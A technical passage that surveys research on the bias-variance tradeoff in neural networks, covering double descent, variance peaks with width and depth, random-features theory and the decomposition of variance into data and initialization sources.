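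The researchers had chosen the setup in which depth did the least harm, much as they had chosen the best step size for each width. Variance still rose with depth in that setup, as it did in the other two. This is fairly convincing evidence that variance increases with depth in fully connected networks, but the size of the increase clearly depends on the training method. They expected that better methods might change the result again, and thought it plausible that variance would eventually level off with depth.

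We can't predict whether variance will rise from the number of hidden units or weights alone, because it also matters where the units are added. Adding units as new layers raises variance, while adding them all to a single layer can lower it. Each extra layer adds 100 hidden units and 10,100 weights, so going from 25 to 200 layers adds 17,500 hidden units and nearly 1.8 million weights.

Width and depth again differed in their effect on optimization variance, the variance due to the starting weights. It increased with depth, while sampling variance stayed roughly constant. Deeper networks trained from different starting weights disagreed more on new inputs, although they all fitted their training data equally well. The researchers connected this with the common view among practitioners that added depth lets a network represent more functions but makes it harder to optimize.

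## Variance that first rises and then falls

Some of the 2018 variance graphs had a hump at small widths, outside the range that interested Neal and his colleagues. Two other groups found a similar hump in test error at about the same time.

### A peak in test error

Belkin and colleagues, who named double descent, saw it most clearly in random Fourier features, a network with one hidden layer. The weights into the hidden units keep their random starting values, and training sets only the output weights. Finding those weights is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve exactly. When many sets of output weights fit the data exactly, the researchers used the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

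They fitted this model to 10,000 MNIST digits. Each of the ten outputs has its own weight for every feature, so an exact fit takes 10,000 features. As they added features, test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000, where the model was useless for classifying new digits. With more features, the error fell again to below its earlier minimum.

Ordinary networks with one hidden layer gave a curve of the same shape on 4,000 digits, but the researchers changed the training method at the interpolation threshold. They started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, because narrow networks are very sensitive to their starting weights, and used random starting weights above it. The change of method could therefore explain part of the change in the curve at that point. They repeated the experiment with random starting weights at every width to check this.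 The results varied more and training error no longer fell steadily, but double descent was still visible.

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, found the peak independently. They trained networks with five hidden layers to tell even digits from odd ones. For an output f and a target y of 1 or −1, they used the error

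½ max(0, 1 − yf)²

The hinge loss is exactly zero once the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1, so a sharp boundary separates networks that can fit all the training data from those that can't. Test error peaked at that boundary and then fell slowly as the networks grew. The researchers compared the boundary to jamming, the point at which grains packed into a container can no longer avoid touching.

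The peak disappeared when they used each network's lowest test error during training instead of its final one. Early stopping therefore hides the peak, which Belkin and colleagues gave as one reason it had gone unnoticed. They also pointed out that the peak covers a narrow range of sizes, so an experiment with only a few sizes can miss it, and that statisticians usually add penalties that prevent an exact fit. However, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back at least to Manfred Opper, about three decades before Belkin's paper.

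### Double descent in larger networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same curve in more modern networks. They used five-layer convolutional networks, ResNet18 (an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections), and transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to translate.

ResNet18 had a clear peak in test error on CIFAR-10 when 15% of the training labels were wrong. With the original labels, test error only levelled off for a while near the interpolation threshold. But some peaks appeared without added label noise, in the translation experiments and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

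The peak moved to larger networks when the researchers added label noise, altered copies of the pictures or more training examples, all of which make the training data harder to fit. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000 because the larger training set had moved the peak to their size.

None of these three studies measured bias or variance at each size, but there was some indirect evidence about variance. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of several networks helped a lot near the threshold. Spigler and colleagues reported from their follow-up work that averaged networks did best there. These results suggest that single networks near the threshold differ greatly from one another. Neal thought that the humps in his variance graphs were probably the same peak.

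### The ResNet34 experiment

Yang and colleagues then measured bias and variance on both sides of the peak. Their main experiment used ResNet34, a 34-layer network, on CIFAR-10. A network of width w has w channels in its first group of layers and 2w, 4w and 8w in the later groups. They varied w from 2 to 64, and the usual value for this data set is 16. The number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the width, so the widest network had roughly a thousand times as many weights as the narrowest.

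They trained the networks on squared error for 500 passes through the data, starting with a step size of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 200 passes. They did not tune the step size separately for each width, so the objection to the 2018 experiment on 100 digits does not apply.

Their variance estimate is simple because each split of the data gives only two networks. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the two networks for one picture. Each is half of f₁ − f₂ away from their average, so the two squared distances add up to

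2 × |(f₁ − f₂)/2|² = |f₁ − f₂|²/2

The variance estimate divides by one less than the number of networks, which is 1 when there are two. For each picture, it equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' class probabilities. For example, if there are only two classes, and one network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate is (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09. The researchers averaged these estimates over the test pictures and over three random splits.

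The two halves of a split share no pictures, so overlap can't make the variance estimate too low. But each network was trained on only 25,000 pictures, so the estimate is for that sample size.

The method was tested for precision by applying it to two separate parts of the data with ResNet18. The two sets of results differed by 0.65% for bias and 3.15% for variance, averaged over the widths.

In the main experiment, bias fell over the whole range of widths, while variance rose to a single peak and then fell. The variance was small compared with the bias, so test error fell throughout and showed no sign of the peak.

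All their networks used weight decay, whereas the 2018 networks used none. When they reduced the weight decay to a fifth of its usual size, the variance curve was higher but had the same shape. They reported no experiment without weight decay, so their results can't show that variance would still fall without it. The 2018 measurements cover that case, but only for fully connected networks.

### Other networks, data sets and losses

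They found falling bias and a single peak in variance in all of these variations, using squared error to measure both:

| Network | Data | Examples per network | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNext29 | CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 3 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 1 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| One hidden layer | MNIST | 10,000 | 1 |
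| One hidden layer | Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 1 |

ResNext29 is a relative of ResNet, VGG11 is an older convolutional network, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. Most of these checks use a single split, so each is weaker evidence than the main experiment, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is due to chance. The networks with one hidden layer are the most relevant to the 1992 claim because they most closely resemble the networks it was about.

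Most image classifiers train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. If a network gives the correct class a probability of p, its cross-entropy loss is −log p. The CIFAR-100 networks in the table trained on this loss, although the researchers measured their bias and variance with squared error. Cross-entropy also splits into bias and variance, but we have to average the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities.

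Let p(k) be the probability that one network gives to class k, and let L(k) be the average of log p(k) over training runs. The central prediction is

r(k) = exp(L(k))/Z

where Z is the sum of exp(L(k)) over all classes, so that the probabilities r(k) add up to one. For the correct class c, the average loss is −L(c). The bias is the loss of the central prediction:

bias = −log r(c) = −L(c) + log Z

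The variance is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the central prediction to the individual ones. This is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

variance = Σₖ r(k)(log r(k) − L(k)) = Σₖ r(k)(−log Z) = −log Z

The two terms with log Z cancel, so bias and variance add up to the average loss.

Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely networks, one of which assigns probability 0.9 to the correct class and the other 0.4. Then exp(L) is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 for the correct class and √(0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.245 for the other, so Z is about 0.845. The variance is −log 0.845 ≈ 0.17 and the bias is −log(0.6/0.845) ≈ 0.34. Their sum, 0.51, is the average of the two networks' losses.

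With only a few networks, this method underestimates variance and overestimates bias. Yang and colleagues used 20 networks at each width, one for each set of 10,000 pictures in four random five-way splits. As they added splits, the curves moved but kept their shapes. With increasing width, bias again fell and variance again had a single peak, but the total loss rose and then fell.

### Three shapes of test error

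Falling bias and a single peak in variance can produce three different shapes of test error, depending on how large the variance is. In this invented example, the bias is the same throughout, and the variance is 1, 3, 6, 4, 2 and 1 at six increasing widths. The last two columns multiply that variance by 4 and by 10:

| Width | Bias | Bias + variance | Bias + 4 × variance | Bias + 10 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
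| 1st | 40 | 41 | 44 | 50 |
| 2nd | 24 | 27 | 36 | 54 |
| 3rd | 16 | 22 | 40 | 76 |
| 4th | 12 | 16 | 28 | 52 |
| 5th | 10 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 6th | 9 | 10 | 13 | 19 |

With the smallest variance, test error falls steadily. Multiplying the variance by 4 gives double descent, and multiplying it by 10 gives a single hump.

A steady fall was the most common result in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. The single hump appeared with cross-entropy, perhaps because that loss has no upper limit. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001, its cross-entropy loss is 6.9, while the squared error for one picture cannot exceed 2. A few confident mistakes that differ from run to run can therefore add a lot to the variance.

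They added label noise to training sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each label had a 10% or 20% chance of being replaced with a random class. A random class is correct one time in ten, so about 9% or 18% of the labels ended up wrong. The noise increased the variance of ResNet34 and changed its test error from a steady fall to double descent.

This helps explain why researchers often had to add label noise to find a peak in test error. Variance also peaked with clean labels, but the peak was too small to outweigh the falling bias. Nakkiran and colleagues found a plateau on clean CIFAR-10, but they didn't measure bias or variance. We would expect a plateau if rising variance and falling bias roughly cancelled.

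If bias keeps falling as the network widens, test error can't peak at a larger width than variance does, because bias and variance are both falling past the variance peak. Test error can peak at a smaller width, where variance is still rising but no longer fast enough to outweigh the fall in bias. The double-descent peak is therefore only a rough guide to where variance peaks.

### Depth

Yang and colleagues also compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. ResNet50 normally uses a different building block, so they rebuilt it with the same block as the other two. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance, and at each depth variance still rose and then fell with width.

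Variance differed between depths by only about 0.01, much less than bias did, so test error usually fell with depth. However, the widest 50-layer networks had slightly more bias than the shallower ones, which the researchers attributed to training difficulties. They found the same general pattern with the block that ResNet50 normally uses, at 26, 38 and 50 layers.

The pattern also held on copies of the test images damaged by blur, random noise and other distortions. Bias and variance were both higher on these copies, but bias accounted for most of the extra error.

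In the 2018 experiments with fully connected networks, variance also rose with depth, but bias fell steadily only with a special initialization. The two studies' results therefore match better on variance than on bias. Over the depths tested, the ResNet results look like the traditional tradeoff, but with a large drop in bias for a small rise in variance.

### How the 1992 and 2018 results fit together

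With a single peak in variance, the 1992 claim and the 2018 result can both be true, but at different widths. Below the peak width, bias falls and variance rises as the network gets wider, as Geman and colleagues wrote. Above it, both fall, as *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* reported for its widest networks. The least-squares formula would also lead us to expect the initial rise in small networks with noisy labels.

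In the 1992 paper's digit graph, variance peaks at about 8 hidden units and then declines, so the graph probably includes networks on both sides of the peak. The paper's claim that variance rises with the number of hidden units should have included an upper limit on that number.

The reconciliation applies only to total variance. Yang and colleagues didn't separate sampling variance from optimization variance, so we can't tell from their curves which of the two produces the peak, or whether sampling variance ever falls.

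### Where the peak lies

The location of the peak depends on more than the number of weights. Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. They found that test error peaks where this number is close to the actual number of training examples. Effective model complexity depends on the labels and the training time as well as the size of the network. A large network can therefore pass through the peak during training, and in some of their experiments test error fell, rose and fell again as training went on.

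Spigler and colleagues measured how many weights their networks needed to fit training sets of different sizes. For random inputs with random labels, this number grew in proportion to the number of examples. For real digits, the number was much smaller and grew more slowly. This makes it more plausible that the 1992 networks for the deterministic sinusoid reached the threshold with fewer weights than targets.

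Variance can peak without an interpolation threshold nearby. Yang and colleagues proved this for a simple linear network with far more examples than weights, where variance can peak while test error falls steadily.

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, located the variance peak in other convolutional networks. (The abstract of this doctoral thesis is dated November 2022, so the measurements are older than the publication year suggests.) Doimo divided the training pictures into five sets of 10,000 and repeated this four times, which gave 20 networks at each width, and used the cross-entropy decomposition of Yang and colleagues. The networks were Wide-ResNet28, a ResNet with 28 layers, and DenseNet40, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. Width here means the number of units in the last hidden layer:

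| Network | Data | Width at the variance peak |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet28 | CIFAR-10 | 32 |
| Wide-ResNet28 | CIFAR-100 | 64 |
| DenseNet40 | CIFAR-10 | 88 |

Bias fell with width in all three cases, while variance rose and then fell. Variance peaked at a width twice as large for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10, as we would expect if a harder task needs a larger network. Researchers don't normally use a Wide-ResNet28 as narrow as 32, so those who train these networks on CIFAR-10 would usually see variance only fall as width increases.

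Doimo places the peak slightly below the interpolation width, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The network widths in the thesis double at each step, so a peak at 32 could be anywhere between 16 and 64. Doimo also estimated that about 64 units in the last layer are enough for a nearly perfect fit on CIFAR-10, and about 128 on CIFAR-100. But those estimates come from networks trained on all 50,000 pictures. Since 10,000 pictures are easier to fit, the threshold for them may be lower, and so closer to the variance peak.

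### Transformers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for transformers in 2025 or 2026, which would mean retraining models of several widths on different data to find their bias and variance. The closest evidence is still the peak in test loss that Nakkiran and colleagues found in their translation models in 2019. The peak suggests that variance rises and then falls in transformers too, but they didn't measure variance.

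*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits the errors of language models into bias and variance, but it uses a different kind of variance. It keeps one trained model fixed and repeats the same task with different examples in the prompt and different random choices in the output. This variance is a measure of how inconsistent one model is, whereas the 1992 claim is about how much a model would change if someone trained it again.

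*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) states that double descent generally does not appear when researchers compare language models or vision transformers of increasing size, and suggests that common training practices such as early stopping may be the reason. A steady fall in test loss doesn't rule out a variance peak, since ResNet34 had both. Many of these models may also still be to the left of any peak, because they train on too much data to fit it exactly. In that case, their variance could be rising with width while their loss falls.

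## Why variance can fall with width

The least-squares formula σ²N/m, which was the best reason to expect variance to rise with width, stops applying once many weight settings fit the data exactly. The variance then depends on which of those settings training finds.

### Linear regression with more weights than examples

Take a linear model with N weights and m examples, where N is larger than m, and start gradient descent with every weight at zero. The gradient of the squared error is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so each step adds some combination of those inputs to the weights. Only one exact fit is a combination of the training inputs. Any other exact fit equals that one plus a part at right angles to all the training inputs, which changes no training prediction and only makes the weights larger. Gradient descent with small enough steps therefore ends at the minimum-norm solution,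 as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out. If no training input is a combination of the others, this solution is

θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where X is again the table of features and y the list of targets.

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* gives the variance of this solution in a fixed design, averaged over the training inputs:

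variance = σ²r/m

Here r is the rank of X, the number of independent directions in the training inputs. In a small model r is usually N, which gives the old formula. In a large model r can't exceed m, so the variance can't exceed σ². If 1,000 features are linear combinations of the same 20 measurements, r is 20, and 100 examples give a variance of 0.2σ² however many such features we add.

The variance at the training inputs can therefore only reach a plateau, so any peak or fall must occur at new inputs.

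### The peak at one weight per example

Hastie and colleagues give the variance at new inputs for features that are independent of one another and have equal variance. The target is a linear function of the features plus noise. Let γ be the number of weights per example, N/m. When N and m are both large, the variance due to label noise is about

σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ is less than 1

σ²/(γ − 1) if γ is greater than 1

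With 100 examples, this gives:

| Weights | γ | Variance at the training inputs | Variance at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 1.0σ² |
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9σ² | 9.0σ² |
| 110 | 1.1 | 1.0σ² | 10.0σ² |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0σ² | 1.0σ² |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0σ² | 0.11σ² |

At new inputs, the model with 1,000 weights has as little variance as a model with 10.

The reason for the peak is easiest to see with one weight and one example. The fitted weight is y/x, so noise of size ε in the target shifts the weight by ε/x. If x is 2, the shift is half the noise, but if x is 0.1, it is ten times the noise. A larger model has the same problem in several directions at once. Let sᵢ measure how far the training inputs extend in direction i (these are the singular values of X). For features with variance 1, the variance at new inputs is

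σ² Σᵢ 1/sᵢ²

where the sum leaves out directions in which the training inputs don't extend at all. With 50 weights and 100 examples, there are 50 directions, and sᵢ² is 100 on average. If they were all equal to 100, the variance would be 0.5σ². They are uneven, which doubles it. As the number of weights approaches 100, some directions have an sᵢ² close to zero, and these few terms make the sum enormous.

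With 1,000 weights, the training inputs span only 100 directions. Each sᵢ² is about 1,000 because every input now has 1,000 features, so the sum is close to 100/1,000, or 0.1.

A model with a single training example shows how a model with many features can fit noise exactly with little effect on its other predictions. Suppose it has N features, each equal to 1 or −1. The minimum-norm solution spreads the noise ε evenly, so each weight shifts up or down by ε/N. At the training input, the effects of these shifts all have the same sign and add up to ε. At a new input, they mostly cancel, and the squared change in the prediction averages σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

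### Why bias need not fall

Spreading the weights thinly also weakens the signal. The minimum-norm solution recovers only the part of the true weights that is a combination of the m training inputs. In N dimensions that is a share m/N of their squared length, on average. If S is the sum of the squared true weights, Hastie and colleagues find that the bias beyond γ = 1 is

S(1 − 1/γ)

This is S/2 with 200 weights and 0.9S with 1,000. A model that always predicts zero has an error of S, so the largest model's variance is low partly because its predictions are small. If S is 5σ², the largest model's total error is about 4.6σ², compared with σ² for the model with 50 weights.

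Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed, so their bias includes the effect of which inputs were drawn. Averaging over the inputs as well moves that effect into the variance. If the inputs have no preferred direction, the average solution is the true weights divided by γ. The bias becomes S(1 − 1/γ)², and the remaining S(1 − 1/γ)/γ counts as variance. Bias still rises with the number of weights under this definition, so the rise doesn't come from holding the inputs fixed.

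In another version of the model, the target also depends on features that the model leaves out. Adding features then brings in missing information, and bias can fall for a while beyond γ = 1. Hastie and colleagues also studied features that are all noisy measurements of the same few hidden quantities, so each extra feature helps the model estimate those quantities. With natural choices of the constants, the total error falls throughout the overparameterized range. They consider this version closer to neural networks.

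### A network with a random first layer

Linear regression has another drawback as a model of width, because adding a weight means adding an input feature, which changes the task. A random-features network avoids this because the number of hidden units can grow while the number of inputs stays the same. In such a network, the first layer stays random and training sets only the output weights.

Yang and colleagues proved that bias falls and variance peaks in an especially simple network of this type. Its hidden units are linear, so each one is just a random weighted sum of the inputs. The theorem assumes that

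- the inputs are normally distributed and independent,
- the target is a linear function of the inputs, with no label noise,
- ridge regression sets the output weights (least squares plus a penalty on the sum of their squares), and
- there are far more examples than inputs or hidden units.

The exact formulas are long, but for a very small penalty we can derive them in a few lines. Let the network have d inputs and H hidden units, with H less than d, and let ρ = H/d. The hidden layer passes on only H random directions of the input. With so many examples, training finds the best prediction that these directions allow, which keeps the part of the true weights that lies in them. On average over random first layers, that part is ρ times the true weights. The missing part has a share 1 − ρ of their squared length. If the target has an average square of 1, then

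bias = (1 − ρ)²

total error = 1 − ρ

variance = (1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ)² = ρ(1 − ρ)

For 100 inputs, the values are:

| Hidden units | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variance is highest when the width is half the number of inputs, and a slightly larger penalty moves the peak to a slightly smaller width. Between 50 and 100 hidden units, both bias and variance fall. Very narrow networks make similar predictions because none of them has learned much. Networks of intermediate width differ more because each has learned a different half of the target, and networks with 100 hidden units make similar predictions again because they have all learned the whole target.

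Yang and colleagues suspected that the penalty causes variance to fall in large models. But in their theorem, variance still falls in large models even as the penalty approaches zero.

The theorem proves that variance can rise and fall with width, but it doesn't explain every peak. It assumes so many examples that it no longer matters which ones the network gets, so all the variance comes from the random first layer. A wide ResNet has far more weights than examples, so applying the theorem to it is an extrapolation.

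Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, analysed random-features networks with nonlinear hidden units and about as many examples as weights. They let the numbers of inputs, examples and hidden units grow in proportion. They proved that, without a regularization penalty, bias never rises with width and stays finite at the interpolation threshold, where variance grows without limit. Variance falls again beyond the threshold.

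d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, found that the bias of such networks is constant beyond the threshold, so only the variance improves there. They used the replica method, a technique from physics that is not a rigorous proof, though simulations with 200 inputs agreed closely with their formulas. Beyond the threshold, random features without a penalty therefore can't reproduce the steady fall in bias that Yang and colleagues measured in ResNets.

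### Variance that belongs to two causes

In 2020 three groups studied whether the peak comes from the choice of training data or from the random starting weights. Their answers appear to conflict because some of the variance arises only when both change.

Suppose there are two training sets and two possible starts, and the four networks make these predictions at some input:

| | Start 1 | Start 2 | Average |
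|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Training set B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each prediction is 2 away from the overall average, so the variance is 4. The 2018 method averages over the starts first. Both training sets then have an average of 4, so the sampling variance is 0 and all of the variance counts as optimization variance. But we could just as well average over the training sets first. Both starts then have an average of 4, so all of the variance seems to come from the data.

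Adlam and Pennington, and independently Lin and Dobriban (2020) in *What Causes the Test Error?*, proposed the same remedy, a standard statistical tool called analysis of variance. It separates the variance due to the data alone, the variance due to the starts alone, and the remainder, which is due to their interaction. In the example these are 0, 0 and 4. Adlam and Pennington proved that this is the only division that treats all the sources alike and stays consistent when we average some of them out.

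They then applied it to their random-features network, treating the training inputs, the label noise and the first layer as three separate sources of variance. Only two parts of the variance grow without limit at the threshold: the interaction between the inputs and the first layer, and the interaction among all three sources. The peak therefore occurs even without label noise, but label noise makes it higher. This fits the earlier experiments, in which wrong labels made double descent easier to see.

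d'Ascoli and colleagues had instead taken out the variance due to label noise first, then the variance due to the first layer, and then the variance due to the inputs. They concluded that the peak comes entirely from label noise and initialization. Lin and Dobriban tried different orders on a linear network with a random first layer. Around the peak, the first layer accounted for most of the variance in the order that d'Ascoli and colleagues used. When they took out the inputs before the first layer, the inputs accounted for most of it. The network and its total variance were the same in both calculations.

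The interaction between the training inputs and the first layer has therefore appeared under several names:

| Analysis | Where the interaction goes |
|---|---|
| *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* | Optimization variance |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | Initialization variance |
| Lin and Dobriban, inputs before first layer | Sampling variance |
| Hastie and colleagues, fixed design | Bias |
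| Adlam and Pennington | A part of its own |

The fixed-design row explains the peak in bias that some theorists had found.

The division also affects what we can conclude from the 2018 measurements. The sampling variance that rose slowly and levelled off was the variance of an average over many starts, which excludes the interaction. Someone who keeps one set of starting weights and changes only the training data will see the interaction too, and could find that a wider network is less sensitive to its data even though the sampling variance in the 2018 sense has gone up. A defence of the 1992 claim that relies on sampling variance therefore depends on whether we average over starts before calculating the variance.

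### Why averaging networks resembles widening them

Suppose we draw k starts and l training sets, train a network on every combination and average all kl predictions. Adlam and Pennington showed that the bias stays the same and the variance becomes

(starts alone)/k + (data alone)/l + interaction/(kl)

Averaging over either the initial weights or the training sets shrinks the interaction enough to flatten the peak, and their simulations confirmed this. When only a limited number of networks can be averaged, they found that it is usually better to vary the initial weights if the networks are narrow and the training sets if they are wide, because wide networks differ little from one set of initial weights to another. Their formula assumes fresh data for each training set, but in practice people usually resample the data they have, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

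Widening a random-features network has much the same effect as averaging networks with different random starts. A network with ten times as many hidden units contains ten groups of random features, and the groups' random errors partly cancel. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that, beyond the threshold, averaging infinitely many networks gives the same predictions as using one infinitely wide network.

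The resemblance fails below the threshold. An average of many narrow networks behaves like an infinitely wide network with an added penalty that grows as the averaged networks get narrower. The average has little variance but keeps the bias of the narrow networks.

Doubling the width also moves the interpolation threshold, but averaging two networks doesn't. For some training set sizes, the doubled network is near its peak in test error, so averaging the two smaller networks works better. With a lot of data, the doubled network does better.

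d'Ascoli and colleagues also tested these ideas on fully trained networks with five layers. They reduced each CIFAR-10 picture to ten numbers, merged the ten classes into two, and averaged 20 networks at each width. By scaling up the output, they could force the weights to stay close to their starting values. Under strong scaling, the test error of the average was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as the theory predicts. With weaker scaling, which lets the weights move more, it was lowest near the threshold and then rose with width. So once averaging had removed most of the effect of the starting weights, wider networks did slightly worse. The researchers measured only the share of wrong answers, so we can't tell whether bias or sampling variance was responsible.

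### Infinite width

The minimum-norm formula shows why the starting weights matter less and less as a random-features network grows. Let hⱼ(x) be the value of hidden unit j at input x, and define

k(x, x′) = (1/H) Σⱼ hⱼ(x)hⱼ(x′)

This function, the kernel, measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to two inputs. Substituting the hidden values for the features in the minimum-norm solution gives the prediction

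f(x) = Σᵢⱼ k(x, xᵢ)(K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ yⱼ

where K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The hidden units appear only through k, and each value of k is an average over H independent random units. Its variance is therefore proportional to 1/H, and going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 makes it a hundred times smaller. At infinite width the kernel is the same for every start, so the optimization variance is zero. The training inputs xᵢ and the targets yⱼ are still in the formula, so the sampling variance remains.

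d'Ascoli and colleagues likewise found that, at large widths, the variance due to initialization falls in proportion to 1/H, while the variance due to label noise approaches a level above zero.

The argument also applies to networks that train all their weights, provided the weights barely change. The output is then nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights, and its slopes with respect to the weights at the start of training serve as the random features. Researchers call this lazy training. Both d'Ascoli et al. and Hastie et al. also assume that the output is about zero before training.

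That assumption matters, as the linear model in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* shows. If each of the N weights starts at a random value with variance 1/N, the starting weights add

|x⊥|²/N

to the variance at a new input x, where x⊥ is the part of x at right angles to all the training inputs. Training never changes the weights in that direction. If the length of x stays the same as N grows, this term vanishes. But if every new feature has variance 1, |x⊥|² is about N − m and the term approaches 1. An infinitely wide model can therefore keep some optimization variance if its random starting function is large enough.

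The same paper has a theorem about neural networks that bounds the variance due to the starting weights by a constant times L²/N. L is the most that the prediction can change per unit of change in the weights, so the bound goes to zero only if L grows more slowly than √N. The theorem also assumes that training changes the weights only along a small set of directions and always reaches the same values there. If the number of these directions stays constant as the network grows, the sampling variance also stays constant. The researchers call their assumptions strong. They cite experiments in which training seemed to happen mainly in a few directions, but nobody has proved this for the networks they measured.

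### How a penalty removes the peak

A ridge penalty acts mainly on the directions that cause the peak. It replaces the factor 1/sᵢ² in the variance with

sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a weak direction with sᵢ = 0.1 contributes 0.8 instead of 100. A strong direction with sᵢ = 10 contributes almost exactly 0.01 with or without the penalty. The price is more bias, because the model now recovers only 9% of the signal in the weak direction.

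The strength of the penalty has to suit the size of the model. Lin and Dobriban report that Nakkiran and other colleagues proved in a 2020 paper that the best penalty removes double descent from linear regression. In Lin and Dobriban's own linear networks, a small penalty that was the same at every size did not remove the peak in test error. The best penalty at each size does remove it, but they proved that the variance still rises and then falls in many cases.

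Nobody knows the best penalty in advance, but Hastie and colleagues proved that cross-validation finds one that works as well as the best one when the data set is large. They also note that stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. This is presumably why early stopping hid the peak in the experiments of Spigler and colleagues.

In every example that d'Ascoli and colleagues plotted, the average of infinitely many networks with hardly any penalty beat a single network with the best penalty, so a penalty does not fully replace averaging. The best penalty can be close to zero. Hastie and colleagues found this for heavily overparameterized models whose features all measure the same few hidden quantities.

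### Networks that learn their features

Most of this theory covers networks whose hidden units are set at random and not trained. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could change the behaviour significantly. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) point out in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* that lazy networks, whose features barely change during training, need enormous numbers of examples to learn some simple rules, such as whether a certain group of inputs contains an even or odd number of ones. A small network that learns its features can represent such a rule easily.

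Some experimental evidence suggests that wide networks average out noise internally even when they learn features. Doimo picked random subsets of the units in the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers. In networks wider than the interpolation width, the units tended to form groups that carried the same information plus independent noise. Once a subset was larger than the interpolation width, its test error fell roughly as one over the square root of its size, as expected from averaging independent noise. These redundant groups appeared only in regularized networks that had reached zero training error. The variance of the 2018 networks also fell, without regularization, so this redundancy can't be the only explanation.

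*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) analyses a network that learns its features. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the average of these squares. A teacher network of the same type generates the targets, and training includes a penalty on the squared weights. The output depends on the weights only through a table of numbers, Z, with a row and a column for each input.

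They found that the result of training can be computed from the teacher's table by adding random noise to the table, subtracting a constant from each of its eigenvalues (the strengths of its independent directions), and discarding those that are now negative. A network with H hidden units can keep at most the H largest that remain. If the noisy eigenvalues are 4, 2.5, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.8, and the constant is 1, only 3, 1.5 and 0.2 remain. Networks with 3, 10 or 1,000 hidden units would all learn the same function, while a network with two would lose the 0.2.

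The solution therefore stops depending on width beyond a threshold, which can be smaller than the number of inputs and falls as the penalty gets stronger. Beyond this threshold, almost every starting point leads to the same learned function, so extra width doesn't change its bias or variance. Neyshabur and colleagues had earlier proved a similar theorem about weight decay, in which a network with enough hidden units does exactly as well as an infinitely wide one.

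The test error in this model can still show double descent as the number of examples grows, but only with label noise. Martin and colleagues didn't divide the error into bias and variance. Their result isn't a full proof, because it assumes that the network's dependence on its own earlier states fades quickly during training. Their simulations agreed very closely with the predictions over a wide range of settings.

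Vaintrob and Hänni have a theorem about infinitely wide networks that learn features, but their networks are Bayesian. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, an infinitely wide network can learn a family of targets from a polynomial number of examples exactly when a network of polynomial width can, where "polynomial" means growing no faster than some power of the number of inputs. These are also exactly the targets that networks of polynomial size can compute.

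The proof randomly selects a limited number of hidden units from the infinitely wide network and shows that the smaller network gives nearly the same output at every input. Bartlett used this kind of selection in 1996. The method is harder to apply here because the hidden units have adapted to the training data, so the proof keeps what they learned in a few important directions and replaces the rest with new random values.

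The amount of data these learners need doesn't explode at infinite width, as it would if variance kept growing in proportion to the number of weights. But the theorem ignores any factor that is a fixed power of the number of inputs, so it can't settle how variance changes between, say, 100 and 10,000 hidden units. Vaintrob and Hänni also don't claim that gradient descent finds the Bayesian solution.

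## Whether a tradeoff returns under another measure of complexity

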